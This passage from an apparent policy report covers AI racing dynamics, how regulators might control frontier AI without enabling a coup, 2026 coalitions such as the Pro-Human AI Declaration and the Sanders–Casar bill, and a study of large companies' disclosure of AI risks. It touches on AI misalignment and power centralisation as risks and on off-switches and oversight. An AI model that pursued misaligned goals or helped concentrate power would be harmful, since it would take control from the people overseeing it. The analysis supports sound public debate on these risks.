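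The stag hunt may also be the wrong model. If a company or country values winning alone more than a safe shared slowdown, it will race even when it trusts everyone else. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he means it, inspections alone won't persuade him to slow down, and other countries would need to offer him something or penalize racing.

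### Can a government stop the race without taking the power?

A single public project with a monopoly on advanced AI would end the race within its country. It would also create the position that coup researchers fear most, the head of a government project whose AI researchers answer only to that person. A private monopolist would still have to worry about the state intervening.

Those who favour central control have a good answer, which is to centralise permission to train AI models but not ownership of them. A regulator could have the power to stop a company from training a model without owning any models itself, just as a nuclear regulator can close a power station without running one. Somebody who captured the regulator could then block training but would not gain control of any models.

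The Sanders–Casar department mostly fits that description. It would review plans, monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of banned ones. But the president would appoint its head, and its expert board could only advise. A president who wanted to punish a critical company could refuse its applications, much as the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its contract terms. That could leave a company allied with the president with a monopoly.

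More independent agencies would help. Suppose a would-be ruler has a 10% chance of capturing any one agency. If three agencies must all approve a dangerous model, the chance of capturing all three is 0.1% if they are really independent, but may still be close to 10% if the same president appoints all three heads. Requiring approval from every agency makes a dangerous project hard to start and easy to stop, which helps with both dangers. However, any one agency could also block a useful model or a disliked company, so companies would need a quick appeal to a court.

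### What do the coalitions of 2026 want?

The broadest coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website lists 42 organisations, and Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, reports more than 100 individual endorsers. Signatories accept only the "spirit" of its 33 principles, so they need not agree on every one.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, published the declaration in March after a meeting in New Orleans. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it, as did the safety campaign groups ControlAI and Pause AI. Individual supporters range from Steve Bannon to Ralph Nader and include Meredith Whittaker, whose work on research capture shaped much of the critical tradition.

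The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) addresses both dangers. It calls for an off-switch, independent oversight and no AI monopolies, and opposes bailouts and any development that would irreversibly limit humanity's choices. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. But the declaration doesn't specify who would enforce these measures, who should own the data centres, or how to stop a government from abusing its oversight. It also omits data workers' pay. One principle defends family bonds against AI, but a feminist would ask who does the caring in those families and whether they are paid for it.

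Labour and safety groups have also cooperated on a smaller scale. In May, the Future of Life Institute added its name to a letter about employers' use of AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

The Sanders–Casar plan has less support. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the declaration, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". The plan mainly covers what companies may build, with little on who should own them.

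The AI Now Institute and the media organisation More Perfect Union hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October. Speakers included the writers Naomi Klein and Arundhati Roy and the former antitrust chief Lina Khan. Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's data-centre moratorium and said the rapid spread of AI isn't inevitable. The event was about public control over companies, and press reports contain much less about controlling AI systems. A week later, AI Now's Kate Brennan urged a *New York Times* panel to focus less on abstract risk and more on the harm companies already do.

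Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have. Landemore and Tang think this won't reassure rivals, because the companies themselves bring in the evaluators and set the risk limits. An assembly could be a witness that all sides believe. It would also be hard for a plotter to use, since it would command no machines. That is also its weakness, because it could tell the world that a country was cheating but couldn't make the country stop.

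### What do large companies say about these risks?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined whether companies publicly acknowledge the 24 risks that the study's expert panel had judged. They collected 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model sorted passages from the documents, and people checked the results.

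| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |
| Racing at the expense of safety | 0% |

Experts had placed power centralisation among the most severe risks. Even among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged misalignment.

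Companies that don't mention a risk may still be acting on it. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 companies reported some precautions, but in too little detail to match them to particular risks. The sample also leaves out companies that weren't publicly traded, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders often talk about misalignment. A supermarket has little reason to discuss an AI-enabled coup, but the lack of any mention is more striking among companies that sell AI or the computers it runs on.

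Mandatory reporting might help. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions. Power is harder to measure than emissions, and a company that had to describe its own dominance as a danger would probably do so vaguely. Regulators could ask for specific figures, such as how many people can use an unreleased model without anyone else seeing what they ask it to do.
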